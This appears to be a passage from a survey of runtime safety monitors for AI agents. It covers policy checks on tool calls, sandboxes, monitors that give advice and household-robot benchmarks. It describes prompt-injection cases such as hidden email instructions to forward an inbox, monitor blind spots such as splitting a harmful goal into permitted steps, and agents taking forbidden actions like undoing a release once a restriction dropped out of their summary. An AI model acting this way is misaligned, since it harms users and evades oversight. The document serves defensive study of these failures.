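Software outside the language model reads each tool call and carries it out. Ordinary code can check a tool call exactly because questions such as whether an amount exceeds 40 have definite answers, unlike many questions about whether a text is toxic.

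Checking the arguments also lets a monitor stop one step without ending the task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. A monitor that judges the whole task might detect the attack and stop the agent, leaving the user without a summary, whereas one that limits who may receive email blocks only the forwarding.

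### Deriving limits from the user's request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write such limits as short lists of rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which has the name "alice". By the time the agent has read the emails, the policy looks roughly like this:

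```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                      and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Suppose an agent's task is to post a summary, and an email tells it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent can't comply, because no rule allows send_email. It receives the reason for the block and a request to try other tools or arguments, and it can still post the summary. Rules can also forbid calls that other rules allow, or set numerical bounds such as amount ≤ 40.

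A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with. In the example, this policy allows only the email search. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, but by then it is reading untrusted text and an attacker might mislead it. A separate program, called a solver, therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, the solver checks whether

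A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If a change only removes permissions, such as restricting Slack messages to "alice", the solver accepts it and it takes effect immediately. Adding send_email grants a new permission, so it needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Removing permissions can still ruin a task. If an attacker gets the model to drop the Slack tool, the solver accepts the change and the agent can't post the summary.

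Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with prompt injections. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a monitor, 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged, and 1.0% when the policy was updated and every expansion was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Approval was needed for 6% of updates. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

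Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Sankar and colleagues found that Progent lowered task success on customer-service tasks from 72.7% to 66.9%, in tests where a smaller model wrote the policies. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) placed Progent among the defences that stopped most attacks but let agents complete few tasks on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents discover much of what they need along the way.

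Google's Conseca also writes a policy for each request. According to *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), its language model receives only the request and the context that the developer trusts. It returns limits on each tool and reasons that a person can review. For example, if the developer trusts the addresses in a company's email system, Conseca can limit the agent to "myteam@work.com" instead of every address at work.com. More trusted context allows tighter limits, but it also gives an attacker more places to interfere with the policy.

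### Permits, requirements and forbids

LEANGUARD, which Sankar and colleagues described in November 2026, uses a fixed policy for each type of business. A permit puts a call in an authorised class. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid rules the call out. For a proposed call in context c, which includes the relevant database records and earlier events, the monitor computes

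allow(c) = (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors.

In words, at least one permit p and every applicable requirement r must hold, and no applicable forbid f may hold. The last term handles missing data. Suppose a rule requires that an order not be "shipped". If the order's status is missing, a carelessly written program might treat the order as not shipped and allow the call. LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and blocks the call.

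Requirements can depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may have to read an order before changing it, and a customer's confirmation covers one exact change and works only once. In one case, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to charge the price difference for an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer and submits a corrected call, which passes.

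The researchers proved in Lean that the program evaluating the rules always agrees with the rules' formal meaning. The proof doesn't cover the translation of a company's written policy into rules, which a language model drafted and the researchers corrected by hand.

### Bare denials and feedback

The main experiment used 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecom, and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task once without a monitor, once with LEANGUARD reporting only that a call had not run, and once with feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

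Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. With it, they made none. The table gives task success.

| Model | No monitor | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

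Bare denials clearly lowered success compared with no monitor (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if denials had no effect). With feedback, success was 1.8 percentage points lower than with no monitor and two points higher than with bare denials, but both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13, respectively).

The evidence that feedback helped agents correct individual calls is stronger. Blocked calls fell from 983 without feedback to 719 with it. After a denial, agents sometimes met the missing requirement and then carried out the action properly. They did this for 48 denied actions with feedback and 34 without, or 9.1% and 5.5% of denied actions (p = 0.02). Tasks that included such a recovery usually succeeded, with 35 successes with feedback and 25 without. Ten extra successes among 1,390 runs is 0.7 percentage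 points, so recoveries can account for at most about a third of the two-point gain.

Only the 27B model succeeded less often after feedback than after bare denials, and this was probably chance too (p = 0.16). The simulated customer's replies vary, so two runs of a task can diverge before the monitor does anything. The results differed on 73 tasks, and in 51 of these neither run contained a denial. Of the other 22, the run with bare denials succeeded on 13 and the run with feedback on 9. The same random variation affects the four models that improved, so their individual gains aren't strong evidence that feedback helps either.

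### Computing a repair

LEANGUARD's third possible response is to work out an acceptable call itself. The search goes through a short list of candidate edits, in order of preference, and looks for arguments x′ that satisfy

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ allow(c with x′ in place of x).

EditOK defines which changes to the original arguments x preserve what the user wanted. In the earlier budget example, 60 of 100 units have been spent and the request is for 70 more. Suppose EditOK accepts any amount below 70 and the candidates are 60, 50, 40 and 30.

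| Candidate | Total spending | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | No |
| 50 | 110 | No |
| 40 | 100 | Yes |

The search stops at 40 and returns it with a proof that the policy allows it. Unlike the quadratic program in a robot's safety filter, the search isn't guaranteed to find the closest permitted value. If the candidates were 55, 45 and 35, it would return 35 even though 40 is allowed. The proof applies only to the current state. If another purchase of 10 units goes through first, 40 is too much, so the repaired call still has to pass the ordinary check.

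Sankar and colleagues ran the search on denials recorded in the experiment. Most of them had causes that a different argument couldn't fix.

| What would fix the denied call | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
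| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

The search proved 88 repairs. All of them changed a payment method or a bill, and none reduced an amount as in the budget example. Sixty-four of them sent a refund to the original payment method.

The agents never received these repairs. In 22 cases, an agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs look useful, but agents that find the right call unaided may also be better at the rest of the task.

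### One set of rules, three responses

An argument to a tool call can be valid and still come from the wrong source. Summers and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to buy another shirt like one the user ordered before. To check out, the agent needs a verification code from the user's email, where an advertisement contains an instruction to buy diet pills as well. The call to buy the pills looks like any other purchase, except that the product number came from the advertisement instead of the user's order history.

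The method, data flow control, stores every tool's inputs and outputs in database tables and tracks which records each new value came from. In this example, a rule can require the product number to come from the shirt's row in the order history. Most of these checks don't need a language model, but a rule can call one to judge text, such as whether a file contains a secret key.

When a call breaks a rule, the monitor returns the failed constraint, an explanation and the names of the tables that hold acceptable values. The agent then writes a database query to get the argument from those tables, and the monitor checks the result. The monitor's response gives the agent more information than LEANGUARD's hint does, because it includes the constraint itself.

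The researchers used AgentDyn to test three responses to a rule violation. The rules were the same each time, and the agent was the open model Qwen3 235B.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no monitor |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Say only that the agent broke a security policy, and let it retry | −10.5 points |
| Return the failed constraint, and let the agent retry | +6.5 points |

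Attack success fell to about zero with all three. Returning the constraint prevented no more attacks than ending the run, but it let the agent finish many tasks that ending the run would have interrupted. The tests of robot arms and driving did not include this comparison with a monitor that stops the agent.

On each of four benchmarks, the method reduced attack success averaged over five models, from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. This gain over no monitor may come partly from the messages themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote rules for each task from the user's request, and one message, "Buy shirt from order history", reminds the agent of its task as well as explaining the violation.

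### When limits are too tight

Limits that fit the task may have no downside. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the safety and security rules for three kinds of agent and found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 rules included requirements about tone, made-up information and common sense.

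The researchers then ran agents with all the rules in their instructions, with and without code to enforce them.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without the checks | Task success without and with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

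The checks prevented all of these violations. Task success rose in every test, though only the last two gains were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call stops an agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the error message helps it find a better one.

LEANGUARD's read-only deployment is an example of limits that don't fit the agents' tasks. Sankar and colleagues let agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The policy stopped most direct attacks but also most legitimate tasks, and its effects varied widely across seven areas of work. The table shows five of these areas.

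| Area | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |

Telecom tasks rarely require changes to records, so the policy stopped almost all attacks there without blocking legitimate tasks. In travel and finance, it stopped every direct attack but also every legitimate task. A usable policy would have to permit some bookings and trades, which would probably let some attacks through.

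A single missing permission can make agents fail many legitimate tasks. With the monitor, the agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks that they completed without it. In 992 of these, the monitor first intervened by blocking the agent from registering a patient.

Smaller mismatches matter too. In the customer-service experiment, LEANGUARD with feedback lowered success on retail tasks by 7.9 percentage points but raised it slightly on airline and telecom tasks. Some of the loss may have come from a retail rule that allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the shop's written policy. The blocked calls included 158 that broke this rule. Overly strict rules also lowered task success for one model, Kimi K2.5, when Summers and colleagues tested data flow control on AgentDojo.

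### File and network limits in Claude Code

Limits can also apply to everything a command does rather than to its text. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve most commands and every file change. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

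Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox as an alternative to permission prompts. The operating system lets commands change files only in the project folder and sends all network traffic through a program that permits only approved sites. These limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. The agent can work within them without asking the user, who decides whether it may go outside them.

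The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, but Anthropic doesn't report how it changed the number of harmful actions or finished tasks. Users might consider the remaining requests more carefully, or they might keep approving nearly all of them.

The case for hard limits is stronger when the user has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A network limit would have blocked the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

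A limit that allows only the right websites can still be too loose. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make it upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The network check approved the transfer because the address was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the credentials of the user's own session.

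### What checks on tool calls miss

An agent can do harm through what it writes, without making a forbidden call. In Sankar and colleagues' read-only tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD. The monitor allowed no calls that changed a record in any of these attacks, and no calls at all in 158 of them. The harm was in the replies, which misstated bills, asked for passport details under false pretences or gave manipulated diagnoses. Among customer-service and travel attacks judged only on the reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2% with LEANGUARD.

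Permitted calls can also be harmful in combination. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could get around Conseca by splitting a harmful goal into steps that each look acceptable. LEANGUARD can track earlier calls, but someone has to write a rule that takes them into account. For example, its policies for the customer-service tasks left out a limit on the total mobile data an agent may add to an account.

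Other actions never reach the monitor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Five of them avoid every type of control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles access to files and networks. For example, a command can start a background program or schedule a job, whose later actions don't appear as tool calls. Claude Code's sandbox also has a gap, because it applies to shell commands but not to the built-in file tools or connected tool servers.

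To measure such gaps, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions under different controls and compared each control's log with a recording from the kernel. The actions covered only four of the 15 routes. One arrangement combined permission checks inside the agent's software with a gateway that inspects traffic to tools. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level monitor, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

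Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but they couldn't have applied the same rules to all of them. A kernel-level monitor can detect that a program is opening a file or contacting a server, but not which tool or task the action belongs to, so it can't enforce a rule such as "send Slack messages only to alice".

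## Restrictions given to the agent as written advice

Some restrictions are hard to write as limits on tools, arguments or files. For example, a user who asks an agent to clear their YouTube history expects it to keep the rest of their browsing history, but probably won't think to say so. Many monitors therefore describe a danger in words when it comes up and rely on the agent to change its plan.

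### The revision loop

When the monitor flags a proposed action, it returns an explanation of the problem, and the agent revises the proposal. The monitor then checks the new version, and the process repeats until a version passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

Unlike an enforced constraint, written advice relies on the monitor to recognise the danger in every new proposal and on the agent to infer from the explanation what would be acceptable. Some monitors hold back the flagged action until a revision passes, so the advice affects only what the agent does next. Others warn the agent but let it go ahead.

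### Advising the agent instead of ending the run

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter monitor trained to check tool calls. It outputs a short analysis, followed by judgments of whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call stems from a prompt injection, and how safe the call is. A surrounding system, TS-Flow, adds its full output to the agent's context so that the agent can reconsider.

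The researchers also put TS-Guard into LlamaFirewall, which ends the run when it detects an attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Benchmark and agent | No monitor | End the run | Advise the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2%, 26.9% | 1.0%, 20.8% | 1.2%, 42.8% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5 14B | 17.6%, 42.6% | 1.1%, 36.5% | 1.8%, 42.7% |
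| ASB, GPT-4o | 80.0%, 48.0% | 5.5%, 46.6% | 6.2%, 49.0% |
| ASB, Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5%, 52.3% | 6.5%, 50.0% | 7.0%, 58.1% |

Ending the run always stopped slightly more attacks than giving advice, as expected when stopping is harmless, but advice always let the agent complete more tasks. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's inputs.

TS-Guard's explanation mattered a great deal. On ASB, attacks succeeded in 26.0% of cases when Qwen2.5 received only the safety rating, compared with 7.0% when it received the full output. The same model judged the calls both times, so the difference must come from how the agent responded. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback. Feedback made no such difference to safety with LEANGUARD, because code blocked every forbidden call.

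Advice from an oversensitive monitor can lead an agent to complete fewer tasks than it would with no advice. With a different monitor, ShieldAgent, in the same loop, attack success against Qwen2.5 on AgentDojo fell to 0.9%, but task completion also fell, from 42.6% to 26.4%.

### Agents that operate a computer

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a monitor for agents that click and type on a screen instead of calling tools. A language model quickly approves steps that clearly serve the task. For any other step, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If it flags the action, it sends this analysis to the agent, which can try up to three times to correct the action.

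The table gives rates without and with DeAction. The first two columns come from tasks with planted instructions.

| Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

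DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents eventually corrected 78% of those. Its checks took about a quarter of each step's time. The tests didn't include a version that only stops the agent, so the gain in completed tasks is relative to having no monitor.

These attacks leave a visible clue, the planted instruction, but the 45 tasks in *OSGuard* have no attacker. *OSGuard* keeps ordinary instructions unchanged and alters the computer so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In the YouTube task, for example, it adds entries from other websites, and the agent should preserve those entries.

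The advice made almost no difference there. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the monitor, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two runs ended after three rejected proposals. The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one but also halted a run that was safe without it.

DeAction's main problem was recognising the danger. In a separate test on recorded actions, it classified 79.9% correctly overall, but only half of those from tasks like these. It labelled 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, and the published scores imply that it classed roughly half or more of the rest as irrelevant to the task. That label would still lead to a block, but the explanation would leave out the danger.

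### Naming the right hazard

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a household robot receives such an explanation. Their monitor, EMBGuard, takes a camera image and a proposed action, such as watering a plant that stands above a power strip. It classifies the action as risky or safe, picks one of seven risk types and describes the hazard. The training data pair risky scenes with similar safe ones, such as the same plant without the power strip, so that the monitor doesn't flag watering any plant as risky.

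For each simulated household task, the researchers took the risky step and gave the outputs of several monitors to three models acting as the robot's planner. They then checked whether the planner's next action matched the mitigation people had chosen, such as moving a blender out of the sink before wiping it.

| What the monitor got right | Planner chose the right mitigation |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk type | 90.4% |
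| Hazard only | 78.5% |
| Risk type only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

Misidentifying the hazard did more damage than misidentifying the risk type. However, the researchers sorted the cases by the monitors' successes and errors instead of assigning good and bad descriptions at random. Scenes that were hard for the monitors may also have been hard for the planner, in which case the table overstates the effect of the descriptions.

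Among the simulator steps it flagged, the 4-billion-parameter EMBGuard named the right hazard only 23% of the time and the right risk type 40%. GPT-5.1 named the right hazard 36% of the time. At the rates in the table, a robot advised by EMBGuard would choose the right mitigation about half the time, no matter how the two kinds of error overlap. EMBGuard also flagged 38.5% of the safe steps. The experiment tested single steps, so it doesn't show how many accidents the advice would prevent or how many chores the robot would finish.

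### Replacing the advice with nonsense

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of advice accounts for its effect. They used their monitor, which forecasts the consequences of actions, to compare three arrangements: no forecasts, forecasts that the agent could request and ignore, and forecasts that could block an action and send it back for revision. The agent and the forecaster were the same model.

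The table shows results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office workflows with rules about access and privacy. Each cell gives a safety score and then a completion score, both out of 100.

| Agent | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Forecasts that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8, 83.6 | 73.4, 84.4 | 85.1, 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5, 88.1 | 70.1, 88.2 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4, 85.7 | 62.5, 84.2 | 74.5, 77.3 |
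| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5, 89.8 | 75.1, 83.3 | 78.3, 85.2 |

Forecasts that could block actions raised every safety score. Optional forecasts raised scores slightly for two agents and lowered them for the other two. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs and nearly always changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. On household tasks, forecasts that could block actions raised the rate of confirmed safe success only for Gemini. Blocking and revising used about six times as many tokens on the office workflows and three times as many on household tasks.

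Small differences in these results may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a forecast on the household tasks, yet its rate of confirmed safe success was 22.0% when forecasts were available and 27.5% when they weren't.

The researchers then altered the advice in the blocking arrangement. In four versions, the forecaster's risk judgement still decided whether an action ran, but the agent received something useless:

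- no explanation at all;
- unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains folders;
- the real explanation with its key words garbled;
- filler of about the same length.

A fifth version reversed the risk judgement along with the advice, so it blocked actions that the forecaster rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. A sixth ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. The paper gives these scores for Qwen3.5.

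| What the agent received after a check | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Observed result from the copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Reversed forecast and judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |

With unrelated text, Qwen3.5 kept the whole safety gain but completed less of its work. Optional forecasts gave it text without a block, and it scored lower for safety than with no forecasts. For this agent, the block seems to have provided the safety, while the explanation helped it find another way to finish. Some of its high safety score with unrelated text may be due to getting less done, since an agent that can hardly act breaks few rules. In the most extreme case, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion with the reversed version.

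GLM also became safer and less productive when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled, but Gemini became less safe and less productive. Replacing forecasts with observed results raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, but barely changed GLM's scores. The content of advice can therefore matter, but a higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean the monitor gave good advice.

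Even sensible advice can fail. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on. A constraint against pouring beside a live strip would have stayed in force until the strip was off or the mug had been moved away from it.

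### Restrictions lost in a summary

Written advice can also get lost during long tasks. These tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The summary tends to record what the agent has done and still has to do, and can easily leave out the restrictions.

In *The Missing Boundary* (September 2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues tested the consequences with five models in simulated workplaces. In one task, the agent must prepare a plan for undoing a faulty software release. Its instructions forbid it to carry out the plan and require it to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check fails, and a tool that would undo the release becomes available. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent caused an unauthorised change, and the agent always had a permitted way to proceed.

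The experiment varied both the agent's memory of the restriction and the availability of the forbidden action in the first six task types, with 300 runs for each combination.

| Restriction in the agent's context | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0% | 9.3% |
| Missing | 0% | 55.0% |

Urgent deadlines had a smaller effect. When the restriction was missing and the action was available, they raised violations from 49.3% to 60.7%.

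In ten more types of task, all with urgent deadlines and the forbidden action available, the agent took that action in 62% of runs without the restriction and in none with it. The researchers then used four of these task types to compare ways of storing the restriction, with 100 runs each.

| What the agent received | Violations |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the restriction | 0% |
| Summary that kept the restriction | 0% |
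| Summary that left it out | 87% |

Summarising was therefore harmless as long as the summary kept the restriction. In the software task, an agent whose summary kept it asked the release owner for permission, while the same model undid the release on its own when the summary omitted the restriction.

The researchers got the 87% figure by deliberately removing the restriction from the summary and choosing four tasks with high violation rates, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. They didn't measure how often ordinary summaries drop restrictions. Some models remained cautious without being told to. Across the ten further types of task, the violation rate without the restriction ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7.

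### Asking the user

Advice to the agent isn't enough when an action is acceptable only with the user's consent. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor that outputs "execute", "ask" or "refuse". For example, the correct output is "ask" when the agent is about to delete one of two files with the same name, and "refuse" when it is about to send internal data to an outsider.

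The monitor assigns a probability to each answer. If "refuse" has the highest, the monitor refuses. Otherwise, it calculates

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and lets the action run if q is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 20% for "refuse". Then q is 0.625. The thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so the monitor would question the user in the first and let the action run in the second.

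On test steps from services it had trained on, the monitor chose the right answer 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best untrained model. It asked a question on 5.1% of steps that should have run without one, and failed to ask on 5.0% of steps that needed one. On an email service it had not trained on, the monitor was right 85.4% of the time and asked unnecessarily on 16.5% of the steps that should have run. These figures measure agreement with labels written under the researchers' own rules. The study didn't measure how many tasks the agents finished or how much harm they caused.

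The questions could burden users heavily even if every one is justified. In the test set, 34% of steps are labeled as needing a question, or about three in a ten-step task. Ordinary work probably has a smaller share of risky steps, but users may still pay less attention as the number of questions grows, as Claude Code's users did. Chen and colleagues discuss this danger but didn't test the monitor with users.

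Notes on what the user has already authorised can reduce the number of questions, and the monitor can take them into account. But like summaries, the notes can be unreliable. In 100 cases that depended on them, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were contradictory or out of date.

### When advice needs enforcement

If designers can name a forbidden action in advance, the monitor should make it unavailable. The agents in Ying and colleagues' experiments never broke a restriction when the forbidden action was unavailable, even if they had no record of the restriction. When the action was available, agents with the restriction in context still violated it in 9.3% of runs on the first six types of task. The case for making an action unavailable is strongest when nobody can undo it, such as permanently deleting records. If the user may later authorise the action, the monitor can make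 it available once they do.

Other dangers are apparent only in context, like the power strip beside the mug. The monitor should then block the action until the danger has gone, and use its explanation to help the agent finish another way. Advice alone is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, or when the monitor raises so many false alarms that blocking would ruin the task. Enforcement adds little if the monitor can't recognise the danger. The monitor in *OSGuard* could block actions, but it didn't recognise the danger in most of the unsafe runs.

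## Six safety monitors compared in one household simulator

Developers usually choose their own agent, tasks and measures when they test a monitor, so published results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues attached six monitors in turn to the same simulated household agent. Most return only a verdict, but two can also make the agent change its plan.

### Safe and unsafe chores

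The benchmark uses 300 unsafe tasks and 300 safe counterparts from *SafeAgentBench*. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft the instructions, then checked them by hand. One unsafe task is to put a fork in a running toaster, and its safe counterpart is to toast a slice of bread. Both kinds take about five actions on average. The unsafe tasks cover ten types of hazard, five to people and five to property.

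The agent is a language model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, that reads the instruction and writes the whole list of actions at once. It received the unsafe tasks as adversarial instructions, in five versions designed to make it comply.

Software checks the final state of the simulated objects in many of the tasks to determine whether the agent caused harm. The simulator can't represent some outcomes, such as a wet laptop, so for the remaining tasks GPT-4o compares the agent's actions with a reference plan. In a user study by Yin and colleagues, a similar judge agreed with people on about 92% of tasks like these.

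The six monitors work as follows:

- Llama Guard 3 Vision, a later version of Llama Guard that also accepts images, classifies the instruction or the finished plan as safe or unsafe.
- EMBGuard also classifies the instruction or the plan. It can explain a hazard in words, but here the agent got no chance to revise its plan.
- MADRA has several language-model agents debate whether the instruction is dangerous.
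- RoboGuard turns general rules into logic formulas for the current scene, and in this benchmark a plan that breaks them triggers replanning.
- AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules just before the action runs.
- RoboSafe also checks each action, but a language model writes its rules during the task. It can block an action or insert a corrective one.

The table shows results for text-only monitors with GPT-4o as the agent. The last column gives the monitor's own processing time per safe task. Dashes mark values that appear only in the paper's charts.

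| Monitor and what it checks | Harm | False positives | Safe tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 47.74% | None | 64.77% | None |
| Llama Guard, instruction | 20.10% | 2.68% | – | Under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, plan | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, plan | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA, instruction | 13.41% | – | – | 9.72 s |
| RoboGuard, plan | 23.85% | – | – | 7.59 s |
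| AgentSpec, each action | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% | 0.00 s |
| RoboSafe, each action | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% | 22.81 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but made the agent nearly useless. With AgentSpec, the agent completed only about three fewer of the 300 safe tasks, but three-quarters of the harm remained. Llama Guard did better than either when it read only the instruction, more than halving harm while intercepting fewer than 3% of safe tasks.

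When the same classifier read the plan instead, harm barely changed but false positives rose eightfold. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan seem riskier out of context. Adding the robot's camera image reduced Llama Guard's false positives to 11.71% of safe plans but raised harm to 34.11%. The type of output was the same each time, so a monitor's input can greatly affect its results.

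Some results also depended on the agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, harm was 41.91% without a monitor, 15.07% with RoboSafe and 24.60% with MADRA, so MADRA lost much of its advantage. With this agent, MADRA intercepted only 5.67% of safe tasks and RoboGuard only 3.34%.

### AgentSpec and the hazards nobody listed

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing safety rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response:

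```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent pours anything, the monitor checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If it isn't, the agent has to stop. The rule defines a permitted set, but the agent receives only a verdict. AgentSpec also offers three other responses: asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, and having the agent reconsider in light of the broken rule.

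In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's own test of AgentSpec on *SafeAgentBench* tasks, harm fell to zero in all ten hazard categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the October benchmark, AgentSpec again reduced safe-task completion only slightly, but it missed most hazards, as it had in an earlier test by RoboSafe's developers.

The rules are the most likely reason. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the dataset's risks, and the pouring rule alone covered 96 dangerous scenarios. A fixed rule does nothing about a hazard its author didn't anticipate. However, Wang and colleagues don't say which rules they gave AgentSpec, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

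Broader rules would catch more hazards but could also stop more harmless tasks. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun asked OpenAI's o1 model to turn a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule, the resulting rule banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering plants.

### How RoboSafe blocks and corrects actions

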